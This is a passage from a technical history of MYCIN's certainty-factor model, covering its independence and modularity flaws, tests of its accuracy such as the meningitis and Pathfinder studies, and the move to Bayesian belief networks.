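Glymour agreed that the assumptions were far too strong, and claimed only that they did not make PROSPECTOR's Bayesian component powerless. His example was rather special, because one finding settled the question. He left open whether Pednault and his colleagues would be right if no evidence could reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero.

Johnson answered that they would still be wrong. He kept the coin toss and gave the other finding probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses. This finding changes the probabilities of the hypotheses from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and rules none of them out. The coin toss is still worthless as evidence, as it must be under his theorem that each hypothesis has at most one relevant finding.

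His proof shows why the number three matters. Writing out both independence conditions for each of n hypotheses and adding the results gives

(n − 2) × P(e₁ and e₂) = (n − 2) × P(e₁) × P(e₂)

For two hypotheses, both sides are 0, and nothing follows. For three or more, dividing by n − 2 shows that the findings must be independent in the whole population, and the theorem follows. Pednault and his colleagues had therefore overstated the restriction, but only by one finding per hypothesis, which is too few for a program that has to accumulate evidence.

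Johnson used an example to show why independence given the negation is the less plausible assumption. Two instruments measure the same quantity, each with its own random error. If we know that the true value is 38, one reading gives no information about the other. If we know only that the true value is not 38, each reading still helps us estimate it, and therefore helps predict the other reading.

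### The alarm and the earthquake

In a 1988 book, Judea Pearl divided modularity into two principles, detachment and locality, and uncertain rules can violate both. *The Certainty Factor Model* explains the principles with logical rules. Given "if e then h" and the fact that e is true, one may conclude h no matter how one came to know e (detachment) and no matter what else one knows (locality).

The usual illustration extends the example of Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm, from a 1983 paper by Jin Kim and Pearl. The two neighbours' calls support the alarm with a combined strength of 0.95, as before, and the alarm supports a burglary with strength 0.99. Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and the radio reports one. Heckerman adds a rule of strength 0.9998 from the newscast to the earthquake and another of strength 0.95 from the earthquake to the alarm.

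Each rule seems reasonable by itself. But MYCIN's functions give a burglary a factor of 0.94 after the two calls and 0.99 after the calls and the newscast. The newscast increases belief in the alarm, which in turn increases belief in a burglary. It should instead make a burglary less likely to Holmes, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. If he hears the newscast and nobody calls, the program still gives a burglary a factor of 0.94, based only on evidence of an earthquake.

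Invented figures show what the correct factors would be. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on 1% of nights, independently of each other, and that the alarm sounds whenever either happens and at no other time. Out of 10,000 nights, 100 have a burglary and 100 have an earthquake. One night has both, so the alarm sounds on 199. The alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 50%, and has a likelihood ratio of 100 and a certainty factor of 0.99. The alarm sounds on all 100 nights with an earthquake, but only one of those nights has a burglary. Once Holmes knows of the earthquake, the probability of a burglary is therefore back at 1%, and the alarm's certainty factor is 0.

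The rule from alarm to burglary therefore needs two strengths, depending on where the belief in the alarm came from. MYCIN keeps only one total for the alarm and does not record its sources, so it cannot determine when to pass the belief on, which is the failure of detachment. In probabilistic terms, the chain from earthquake to alarm to burglary wrongly assumes that earthquakes and burglaries are conditionally independent given the alarm.

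Pearl distinguishes diagnostic inferences, which run from effect to cause, from predictive ones, which run from cause to effect. When the calls increase belief in the alarm, the inference is diagnostic, and the increase can support a further diagnostic inference to a burglary. When the earthquake increases that belief, the inference is predictive, and the increase should not support a diagnostic inference to a burglary. MYCIN does not label its rules as diagnostic or predictive.

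An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary. Heckerman tries one with a strength of −0.7. The next table shows the results of applying MYCIN's functions with this rule included.

| What Holmes has heard | Factor for burglary | With the extra rule | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calls only | 0.94 | 0.94 | A burglary becomes more likely |
| The newscast only | 0.94 | 0.80 | No change |
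| The calls and the newscast | 0.99 | 0.96 | Less likely than after the calls alone |

Heckerman objects that the earthquake should count against a burglary only if there is an alarm to explain. Without the calls, the newscast should not change the belief in a burglary, but the new rule applies regardless. Locality fails because the right strength for the rule depends on other facts.

With these numbers the repair is also too weak, because the calls and the newscast together still give more support than the calls alone. A strength of −0.94 works better, since the newscast alone then gives 0 and the calls and the newscast together give 0.79. However, −0.94 is only the number that cancels the path from the earthquake through the alarm. It does not measure any relation between earthquakes and burglaries, and anyone who later revised the alarm rules would have to revise it too. Clancey had warned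 in 1976 that adjusting a rule's factor to correct the program's performance violated the idea that each rule is an independent piece of knowledge.

Lecture slides from UC Irvine give a shorter example. Wet grass suggests rain, but not if the sprinkler is known to have been on, so locality fails. A running sprinkler implies wet grass, and wet grass suggests rain, but a running sprinkler does not suggest rain, so detachment fails.

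Heckerman and Horvitz's general result is that if one finding in an inference network bears on two hypotheses, as the alarm does on burglary and earthquake, the rules linking it to them cannot in general be modular once other evidence also bears on either hypothesis. They found it hard to imagine a practical domain with neither findings like this nor three or more competing hypotheses. They also thought every other method of adding uncertainty to rules had similar limitations, though they demonstrated these only for certainty factors.

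According to *The Certainty Factor Model*, uncertain rules are not modular because they summarise influences that they do not mention. In the invented figures, the alarm rule has a strength of 0.99 instead of 1 only because earthquakes set off the alarm on 1% of nights without a burglary. The strength already accounts for earthquakes, so it is out of date once Holmes learns whether one occurred. A logical rule has no hidden exceptions of this kind, so new information cannot weaken it.

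### Three reports of one interview

The same article takes an example from Max Henrion about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that fallout has killed thousands of people. Three reports are much more convincing than one, until we learn that they all come from a single telephone interview. If each report has a strength of 0.6, MYCIN combines them to 0.94 whether or not they share a source. On the likelihood-ratio reading, this multiplies the odds by about 16, while a single report would multiply them by only 2.5.

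Heckerman classifies this as another failure of detachment, because the right way to combine the reports depends on where they came from. If the sources are negatively correlated, so that they rarely agree, MYCIN instead gives the evidence too little weight.

An expert who knew about the interview in advance could put it into the rules. Each report would support the conclusion that the interview took place, and one rule of strength 0.6 would lead from the interview to the deaths. However many reports came in, the result could never exceed 0.6. The alarm links the two calls to the burglary in the same way. Clancey had suggested something similar in 1976, advising rule writers who found a puzzling combination of findings to define a new parameter that would explain the connection. But people often discover a common source only after they have heard the reports, when the rules are already written.

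A fixed discount for related findings would not solve this either. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that reports can agree because their sources share evidence, have talked to each other, or have the same training. These cases can produce the same correlation but call for different conclusions. Dependence can also strengthen evidence. If a measuring device may not work, repeated positive results from it also increase confidence in the device, and can sometimes support a hypothesis more than the same number of positive results from different devices.

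### A rule for every combination

One can force any of these examples into rules by writing a separate rule for each combination of observations. For the three urns, Heckerman and Horvitz need six rules about the first urn instead of two. The first ball has a factor of 0, whatever its colour. After that, a ball of the same colour as the first has a factor of −0.5, and a ball of the other colour 1. These rules give the right answers, but four of the six must include the first draw as well as the current one.

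For a simpler version of the alarm story, with one telephone call and one radio announcement, they write four rules about a burglary.

| | Announcement | No announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| No phone call | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Three more rules deal with the earthquake. The alarm is now missing from this set, although it is the only connection between a telephone call and a newscast. An expert reading the rules could no longer see why the numbers are what they are.

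The number of rules also grows quickly. Holmes next realises that it is the first of April and remembers the prank he played on his neighbour a year before. The date affects only how seriously he should take her call, but it doubles the burglary rules from four to eight. If the radio announcement is garbled and he has to infer the earthquake from ten yes-or-no clues, the clues can form 1,024 patterns, or 2,048 once the rules also take account of the call. That is as bad as the table of joint probabilities that the MYCIN team had thought impossible to collect. Heckerman and Horvitz recommended belief networks instead, in which the date would change only the probabilities for the telephone call.

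One defence of rules is that they need not cover every combination of findings if only a few findings depend on one another and the expert groups those in a single rule, as Shortliffe and Buchanan had advised. Three yes-or-no findings have only eight combinations, and an expert may care about two or three of them. Clancey proposed fixing his umbrella rules this way, with one rule for the forecast in summer and another for the forecast, summer and clouds together.

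The merged rules must not apply at the same time as the rules they replace, or the program will count the same facts again. Clancey therefore wanted the rules about each conclusion to exclude one another unless their premises were unrelated. For example, a rule about the forecast alone would also have to require that it was not summer. He accepted that using larger rules might require many more rules, but he thought the team could then at least be sure that an expert had found each combination plausible. Such rules are less modular even in the syntactic sense, because adding one may require editing the conditions of several others.

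Grouping works well for a small cluster of related findings but badly for MYCIN's main question, which organism a patient has. Suppose that ten yes-or-no findings bear on which of ten organisms is present, and that the findings are independent given each organism. Naive Bayes is ideal for this case and needs only 100 conditional probabilities and the priors. But Johnson's theorem applies to groups of findings as well as to single ones. If the groups must be independent given each organism and given its negation, only one group can bear on any organism, and it must contain all the relevant findings. An exact set of rules could then require a separate strength for each of the 1,024 patterns of findings and each organism, or 10,240 in all.

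## Tests of how much the errors mattered, 1979 to 1990

An exact set of rules for MYCIN's main task could have needed thousands of separate strengths. MYCIN had about 500 rules, many with roughly chosen strengths, but specialists still rated its advice highly. Tests from 1979 onwards partly explain why. Some used MYCIN itself, and others compared its arithmetic with probability theory on invented problems or in another medical field.

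### Ten patients with meningitis

The Stanford group first tested MYCIN on patients who had bacteria in the blood. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, describes two studies of 15 patients each, in which most of the experts approved of the program's performance in about 75% of cases. The team had hoped for 90%. But the experts knew they were judging a computer, and one doubted that "the computer has an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Also, no one knew what rating a human specialist would have received.

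Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a fellow in the same specialty, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries, which ended where treatment began. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order, without knowing that one prescriber was a program.

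| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
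| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too little to show that it was better, but the result puts the program at about their level. The treating physicians also covered every treatable organism, by giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's prescriptions did not get approval from a majority of the judges in three cases. In each, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many of the judges wanted two drugs.

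The judges often disagreed. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student who reanalysed the data, found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Since just over half of the ratings were favourable, two people rating at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. Letsinger also found that 37 of the 800 ratings were inconsistent, for instance because a judge had accepted a treatment from one prescriber and rejected the same treatment from another. With only ten cases and this much disagreement, the study could not have detected a modest loss of accuracy from the combining functions.

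Yu and colleagues tested the whole MYCIN program, including its rules, its questions and its method of choosing drugs. They did not compare it with a version that combined evidence differently, so the study was not designed to isolate the effect of the certainty factors. Their explanation of the good result did not mention certainty factors. They credited the detail of the medical knowledge, how up to date it was, the experience of the clinicians behind it and the systematic way the program applied it.

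### Rounding every certainty factor

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested the certainty factors directly on the same ten cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that they rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and ran the cases again. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They rounded negative factors in the same way and did not change the 1977 combining function. The second column of the table shows how such rounding affects 0.2 and 0.8, the two values around which MYCIN's uncertain rules clustered.

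| Intervals | 0.2 and 0.8 become | Same organisms and treatment | Different organisms | Different treatment as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also counted in the column before it. With three intervals, the list of organisms and the treatment both stayed the same for five of the ten patients. With two intervals, the list changed for nine patients, but seven of the ten would still have received the same drugs.

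The second column helps explain the jump between three intervals and two. On the coarsest scale, a rule of strength 0.8 becomes proof and overrides all opposing evidence, while a rule of strength 0.2 disappears. All of Yu's weak meningitis rules, which had alarmed Clancey in 1976, disappear too. Surprisingly, some treatment recommendations still did not change.

MYCIN's short reasoning chains and single-rule conclusions, which Clancey had already noted, help to explain the stability. The treatments changed less than the lists of organisms because one antibiotic often covers several organisms.

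*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concludes that the factors could move by 0.2 in either direction, which somewhat overstates how much error MYCIN could tolerate. Rounding the factors to three intervals moves each by at most 0.17, yet it changed half of the organism lists. The claim is more accurate for treatments, since only one changed.

The experiment also measured only how often MYCIN's answers changed, so an answer that was wrong at the start could stay wrong throughout. Rounding never puts a weaker rule above a stronger one, and two rules that count the same finding twice do so on any scale. The test therefore shows that experts did not need to choose carefully between 0.7 and 0.8, but it provides no evidence about the independence assumptions.

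The team concluded from this, in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, that experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength. The chapter described the program's results as a rough sorting of hypotheses into high, medium, low and no support, a much smaller claim than the 1975 definition had made. The order within each group depended too much on subjective numbers and on the combining scheme to be taken precisely.

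### What the numbers in the rules measured

Good treatment could not confirm that MYCIN's certainty factors were sound measures of belief, because many of them also reflected the harm of missing an organism. For example, one rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because missing it is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that *Pseudomonas* has a probability of 0.1 and another organism has a probability of 0.3, but leaving *Pseudomonas* untreated would do five times as much harm. The expected harm of ignoring *Pseudomonas* is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the other organism, so a physician who could cover only one should cover *Pseudomonas*. A program that gives *Pseudomonas* the higher factor therefore recommends the right drug, even though it ranks the less probable organism first.

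Some rules existed mainly for this purpose. One raised the factor for *Pseudomonas* further, but only if the program already suspected the organism and the patient had a skin lesion called ecthyma gangrenosum. *Major Lessons from This Work* suggests that certainty factors are better understood as "measures of importance" than as measures of probability or belief. It concedes that the attempt to justify them through probability theory was flawed. The team could in principle have kept probabilities and costs separate, but they thought this required more precision than their experts could or would supply.

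Adjusting rules for the harm of missing an organism creates a problem when the rules combine, because that harm should enter a decision only once. If an expert doubles the odds in each of three rules to allow for the harm, and all three apply, the program multiplies the odds by eight even though the harm is no greater. An author's doubt about rules causes a similar problem. Two rules given certainty factors of 0.2 because their author did not fully trust them combine to 0.36, even if the doubt about both comes from the same small set of patients.

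The team also set some certainty factors to compensate for how the program combined evidence. They wanted several overlapping lines of reasoning, so that a missing test or a faulty rule would not ruin a consultation, and they admitted that this conflicted with the model's independence assumptions. Where they could not put related findings into one rule, they set the factors on the separate rules as a compromise between having all the findings and missing most of them. A factor chosen this way may produce good advice inside MYCIN, but it no longer estimates how strongly one finding supports one hypothesis. Anyone who corrected the combining function would have had to revise these factors too.

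### Simulations against a probabilistic standard

Builders of expert systems commonly believed that the choice of method for handling uncertainty made little difference to the results. Ben Wise and Max Henrion looked for experiments that tested this belief and found none. Their 1985 conference paper, *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, proposed a way to run such experiments.

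A set of rules does not determine all the probabilities, so they first had to choose a standard of comparison. Among all the probability distributions that fit the rules, they took the one with maximum entropy, which adds the least further information. When evidence arrived, they changed this distribution as little as the evidence allowed, a method known as minimum cross-entropy updating. They then applied MYCIN's functions to the same rules and evidence, using the original definition to convert between certainty factors and probabilities, and measured the difference. The standard is reasonable, but it is not the only possible one, and its answer can also be wrong if findings overlap in a way that the rules do not mention.

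Wise and Henrion's example had nine rules for inferring four kinds of nuclear reactor accident from ten observations. In one test, MYCIN's estimates for the intermediate conclusions were off by 0.237 on average, compared with 0.077 for a method that assumed independence throughout. MYCIN tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. They ran only four tests on this one set of rules and called the results primarily illustrative.

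Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, extended the method to 36 small sets of up to twelve rules and tested each set on between 16 and 256 combinations of evidence. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with the standard, 0 no better than random guessing, and −1 the worst possible answer. The next table gives average scores for individual rule sets.

| Method | Worst average score | Score where several rules bear on one conclusion |
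|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| MYCIN, changed to use negative premises | 0.011 | 0.997 |
| Conditional independence given the conclusion | 0.643 | not reported |

MYCIN's best average was 0.998, and all three methods usually gave accurate results. The other systems Wise tested, including PROSPECTOR's method and one based on fuzzy sets, each did worse than random guessing on at least one rule set.

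MYCIN did worst on a simple problem in which several rules bore on one conclusion and the evidence was conditionally independent. It scored 0.517, while the changed version in the second row scored 0.997. The only difference is that the changed version counts a premise with a negative factor against the conclusion, whereas MYCIN discards the rule. Both versions merge rules with the same function, so that function, which had attracted most of the theoretical criticism, does not explain MYCIN's low score.

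The same change made other results much worse, because MYCIN's errors had been cancelling each other out. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN uses only the smallest certainty factor. When some conditions have support and others do not, the changed version therefore responds to the evidence against one condition and ignores the evidence for the others. The original MYCIN leaves the conclusion's certainty factor unchanged, which is often more accurate than a large change in the wrong direction.

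Ignoring all but one condition can also leave belief almost unchanged when it should rise sharply. Suppose a premise has two independent conditions, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If a test proves the second and there is no new evidence about the first, the probability that both are true rises from about 0.05 to 0.95. By the original definition, the factors are 0 for the first condition and 1 for the second. MYCIN takes the minimum, 0, as the factor for the premise, which means no change in belief.

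Wise also ran a regression on the simulated patients that Shortliffe and Buchanan had used to test their functions. It showed that MYCIN moved belief only about 51% as far as it should have. Since merging rules tends to exaggerate evidence, Wise attributed the shortfall to the functions for "and", "or" and chains, and suggested improving those first. This was a useful correction to the theoretical papers, which had mostly dealt with the merging function. Its importance depends on how often real rules have several uncertain conditions, though, and many conditions in MYCIN were certain.

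These simulations used the 1975 definition for every factor, but the people who wrote rules seldom followed it. Experts and programmers adjusted the numbers until a system worked. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013) therefore tuned the numbers for each method in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, a study from the late 1980s. They generated 109 random problems, each with two findings and one conclusion, and had a computer search for the settings that brought each method closest to the probabilistic answers.

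| Method after tuning | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Weighted sum of the two findings | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| A separate probability for each combination of findings | 0.006 | 0.036 |

Even ideal tuning left MYCIN no more accurate than a weighted sum, and the two methods made errors on the same problems. When the evidence is certain, a weighted sum is exact if each finding adds the same amount of probability whether or not the other is present. Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.1 with neither finding and 0.3 with either one alone. A weighted sum gives 0.5 for both together. If the true probability is 0.9, the discrepancy is 0.4, and the formula that Wise and colleagues fitted to MYCIN's errors gives a predicted average error of about 0.05 over the whole problem.

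The last method in the table avoids most of this error by storing a number for each of the four combinations, which is practical for two findings but not for many. An average error of five percentage points may be tolerable when the numbers only need to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones. Real experts could not tune this well, because they would not have the correct answers to tune against. In a related experiment, *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013), people learned an invented subject by practice and then built a system for it with one of six methods. On some types of problem, the systems built with EMYCIN's and PROSPECTOR's methods were significantly less accurate than the others.

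### Pathfinder

Pathfinder was a large program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue samples. The stakes were high, and the task was hard enough that non-specialists disagreed with experts in as many as half of the cases in studies cited by *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019). The developers first tried production rules and scores that were not probabilities, then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. After running a few cases, he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

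Heckerman (2013) followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a paper from the late 1980s. All three methods used the same prior probability of each disease and probability of each finding given each disease, both supplied by Nathwani. The first method was naive Bayes. The second multiplied likelihood ratios separately for each disease, which also assumes that findings are independent given that the disease is absent, as MYCIN's merging function does. This assumption is inconsistent with 51 competing diseases, and the probabilities did not add up to 1, so Heckerman rescaled them.

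The third method came from the team's early reading of Dempster-Shafer theory. It used the posterior probability of a disease given each finding as that finding's strength, and combined the strengths with MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence. In effect, it treated a posterior probability as a change in belief, a mistake people can easily make when answering MYCIN's question "how much certainty?" If a disease has a prior of 0.2 and three findings have no bearing on it, each gives a posterior of 0.2, and the formula combines them to give 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. A finding that rules the disease out has a strength of 0, so it leaves the result unchanged.

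Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and listed the findings. Nathwani saw only this list, stated how probable each disease was, and then rated the three methods' answers from 0 to 10. Heckerman dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the list confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a belief of zero.

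A second measure took account of the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. Nathwani imagined having one disease while his doctors diagnosed another, and said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy instead. The table shows how much worse off an average patient would be than with the best diagnosis based on Nathwani's own probabilities, measured in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

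| Method | Nathwani's rating, out of 10 | Extra loss, in micromorts | Best diagnosis chosen, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 |
| Separate likelihood ratios | 7.33 | 831 | 17 |
| Posteriors merged as strengths | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 |

Using posteriors as strengths did very badly, with an extra loss compared with naive Bayes equivalent to about a 1 in 100 chance of death. Heckerman suspected that ignoring unfavourable findings did more damage than counting the priors repeatedly. MYCIN had rules with negative factors and usually combined fewer rules, so its experts' confusion between belief and change in belief would have done less harm.

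The difference between the first two methods is smaller but more relevant to the assumption that Johnson had criticised. Nathwani preferred naive Bayes, with a significance level of 0.07, which is suggestive but short of the usual 0.05. The ratings differed because assuming that findings are independent when a disease is absent generally spreads probability too evenly. In Heckerman's example, three equally likely diseases produce each of many findings with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. After ten such findings, naive Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. With separate likelihood ratios, each finding raises the probability of both the first and second diseases, because it is more common in each than it is on average in the other two diseases. Their probabilities become 0.998 and 0.76, which rescale to 0.57 and 0.43. With more findings, the method would approach an even split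 between them.

In five of the 24 cases, however, Nathwani preferred the flatter answer. The team had merged obviously related findings, such as the size and distribution of dead tissue, but other findings were related in subtler ways. Naive Bayes counted these as separate evidence, which made its answers too confident. The second method overcounted them too, but its tendency to flatten answers partly compensated, so two wrong assumptions could again give better results than one.

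The flatter answers did not make treatment worse, and the reason resembles MYCIN's luck with antibiotics. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so a less decisive answer seldom led to a different choice. Some mistakes between lymph-node diseases are very harmful, however. A patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks, but if a doctor mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the chance of a cure can fall from 90% to less than 20%. Errors that had no effect on these 24 patients would matter in a field with more close calls between diseases that are dangerous to confuse.

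Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields. Nathwani had supplied the probabilities, the preferences and the verdicts, so the test measured how faithfully each method used one expert's knowledge. Heckerman also calculated the likelihood ratios from Nathwani's probabilities, because Nathwani found the ratios much harder to estimate directly. For a program with certainty factors, an expert would have had to estimate numbers of that harder kind, and the comparison leaves out any errors this would have added.

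## Belief networks and the later use of certainty factors, 1987 to the present

Naive Bayes did well in the Pathfinder test, but it still counted related findings as separate evidence. A belief network, or Bayesian network, lets the expert state which variables are related and then applies probability theory to those relationships. Heckerman and Horvitz recommended such networks in 1987 as a replacement for uncertain rules. *The Certainty Factor Model* lists the geneticist Sewall Wright (1921), I. J. Good (1961) and W. Rousseau (1968) among those who had already developed the idea independently.

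### The alarm story as a network

A belief network has two levels. The upper level is a graph with a node for each uncertain variable and arrows, or arcs, between some of the nodes. An arc from one variable to another means that the probability of the second may depend on the value of the first. No path along the arcs may return to its starting point. The lower level is a set of tables, one per variable. Each table gives its variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to that variable.

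Mr. Holmes's alarm story needs six variables. The next table gives the probabilities from *The Certainty Factor Model*.

| Variable | Arcs from | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast | earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
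| Watson's call | alarm | 0.8 with the alarm, 0.4 without |
| Mrs. Gibbons's call | alarm | 0.4 with the alarm, 0.04 without |

A missing arc also represents an assumption. The network has no arc from burglary to Watson's call, which means that once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, a burglary makes no difference to the probability of the call. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that this would be false if Holmes thought his neighbour might be the thief. He could then add an arc from burglary to the call, and the table for the call would need four entries instead of two.

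Because of these claims, one can find the probability of any complete story by multiplying one entry from each table:

P(b, e, a, n, w, g) = P(b) × P(e) × P(a|b, e) × P(n|e) × P(w|a) × P(g|a)

Here e stands for the earthquake, and each of the other letters is the initial of its variable. A full table for six yes-or-no variables would need 63 separate probabilities, but the network needs only 12. To find the probability of a burglary, the program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of values that fit what Holmes has observed, then finds what share of that total comes from combinations that include a burglary.

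A variable can also have more than two values. For the three urns that no pair of modular rules could describe, a single variable with three possible values identifies the urn and has an arc to the colour of each ball. The network therefore doesn't need a separate probability for "not the first urn".

### Before and after the newscast

One way to find how likely a burglary is after both neighbours call is to count cases over 10 million nights. A burglary happens on 1,000 of them, and the alarm sounds on 950 of those. Both neighbours call on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of nights with an alarm, which gives 304 burglary nights with both calls. They both call on 0.4 × 0.04 = 1.6% of nights without an alarm, so the other 50 burglary nights add about one more.

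On the other 9,999,000 nights, the alarm sounds about 100,600 times and leads to about 32,200 pairs of calls. Another 158,400 pairs come on nights with neither a burglary nor an alarm. Only 305 of about 190,900 pairs of calls follow a burglary, so the probability of a burglary after a pair of calls is 0.0016. This is 16 times the probability before the calls, but still very low.

If Holmes then hears the newscast, an earthquake becomes a likely explanation. On nights with such a newscast, the alarm has a 12% chance of sounding without a burglary, instead of 1%. The probability of two calls on a night without a burglary therefore rises from 1.9% to 5.2%, while on a night with a burglary it stays near 30%. The likelihood ratio of the two calls falls from 16 to 5.9, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0006.

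The next table compares the network's outputs, converted to certainty factors on the scale that fits the 1977 function, with the results of MYCIN's rules.

| What Holmes has heard | Probability of a burglary | Factor from the network | Factor from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Both calls | 0.0016 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The newscast only | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

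The two methods agree about the calls to two decimal places. The rule from alarm to burglary had a strength of 0.99, and the network's tables give the same number because the alarm is about 94 times as likely with a burglary as without one. The rules go wrong when the newscast arrives because they pass its support for the alarm on to a burglary, not because Heckerman chose bad strengths. In the last row, the rules would put the probability of a burglary at about 0.008, more than 13 times too high.

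In the network, the newscast raises the probability of the alarm from 17% to 73% and lowers the probability of a burglary. The drop for burglary follows from the alarm's probability table, so no one had to write a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries. It disappears automatically if nobody calls.

### Modularity for one variable at a time

Heckerman and Horvitz proposed a weaker kind of modularity to replace the one that uncertain rules lack. Call the variables with arcs into x its direct predecessors, and the variables one can reach from x by following arcs its successors. The condition is then

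P(x | everything that is not a successor of x) = P(x | the direct predecessors of x)

This means that once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning about the burglary, the earthquake, the newscast or Watson's call does not change the probability of Mrs. Gibbons's call.

This modularity is local because each independence claim concerns one variable, and the expert decides whether to make it. MYCIN's merging function instead imposes independence on every set of rules that share a conclusion, whether or not the expert believes it holds.

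The practical benefit is that the network is easy to change. Adding a variable requires new probabilities only for that variable and the variables it points to. The April Fools' prank doubled the number of rules, but in the network Holmes only has to add a variable for the date, with an arc to his neighbour's call. Heckerman and Horvitz explain that he needs no arcs from the date to the burglary or the radio report, because burglars do not observe the holiday and radio announcers take their jobs somewhat seriously.

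Suppose that Mrs. Gibbons was the victim of the prank, and that on this date she would call even without an alarm with probability 0.2 (an invented figure) instead of 0.04. The probability of a burglary after the two calls then falls from 0.0016 to about 0.0004.

The expert still has to think about the whole graph before adding a variable, because the new variable may create or remove dependencies among the old ones. Deleting a variable can even make a network larger. If the alarm were deleted, both calls would depend directly on burglaries and earthquakes, and the calls would need an arc between them, since one would still make the other more likely. Watson's table would have four entries and Mrs. Gibbons's eight, and the network's total would rise from 12 probabilities to 16. *The Certainty Factor Model* therefore claims only that networks are a great improvement, and accepts that uncertain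 knowledge in a network is less modular than logical knowledge.

### From cause to effect

A MYCIN rule must be written in the direction the program uses it, from finding to hypothesis. A belief network can reason in either direction, regardless of the direction in which experts state their knowledge. For example, Holmes supplies the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm, and the program calculates the probability of a burglary given the alarm.

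If burglaries became ten times as common, Holmes would change only one entry in the network, the prior probability of a burglary, from 0.0001 to 0.001. The 0.95 probability that a burglary sets off the alarm would remain correct. But the probability of a burglary given the alarm would rise from about 0.9% to 8.6%, so anyone who had stored it as the strength of a rule would have to revise it.

Experts who prefer to reason from effect to cause can point arcs in that direction. If Holmes finds it easier to judge how far to trust a newscast than how often earthquakes make the news, he can reverse the arc from earthquake to newscast. Reversing arcs can require adding others, however. If the arcs ran from the alarm to its two possible causes, burglary and earthquake would need an arc between them, because they are dependent once the alarm has sounded. Pointing arcs from cause to effect often keeps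 the graph sparse.

Belief networks also let people draw a qualitative graph first and add the probabilities later. This helps because, according to *The Certainty Factor Model*, people can say whether two things are related much more easily than they can put a probability on the relation. They need to state only the direct relations. Holmes doesn't have to state that burglaries and newscasts become related only once a neighbour calls, because an algorithm can derive this from the arcs alone.

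### The cost in numbers and computing time

The table for a variable doubles in size with each yes-or-no variable that points to it. The alarm has two possible causes, so its table needs four probabilities. Fever might have 20 causes, and its table would then need more than a million. Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledged this problem in a footnote.

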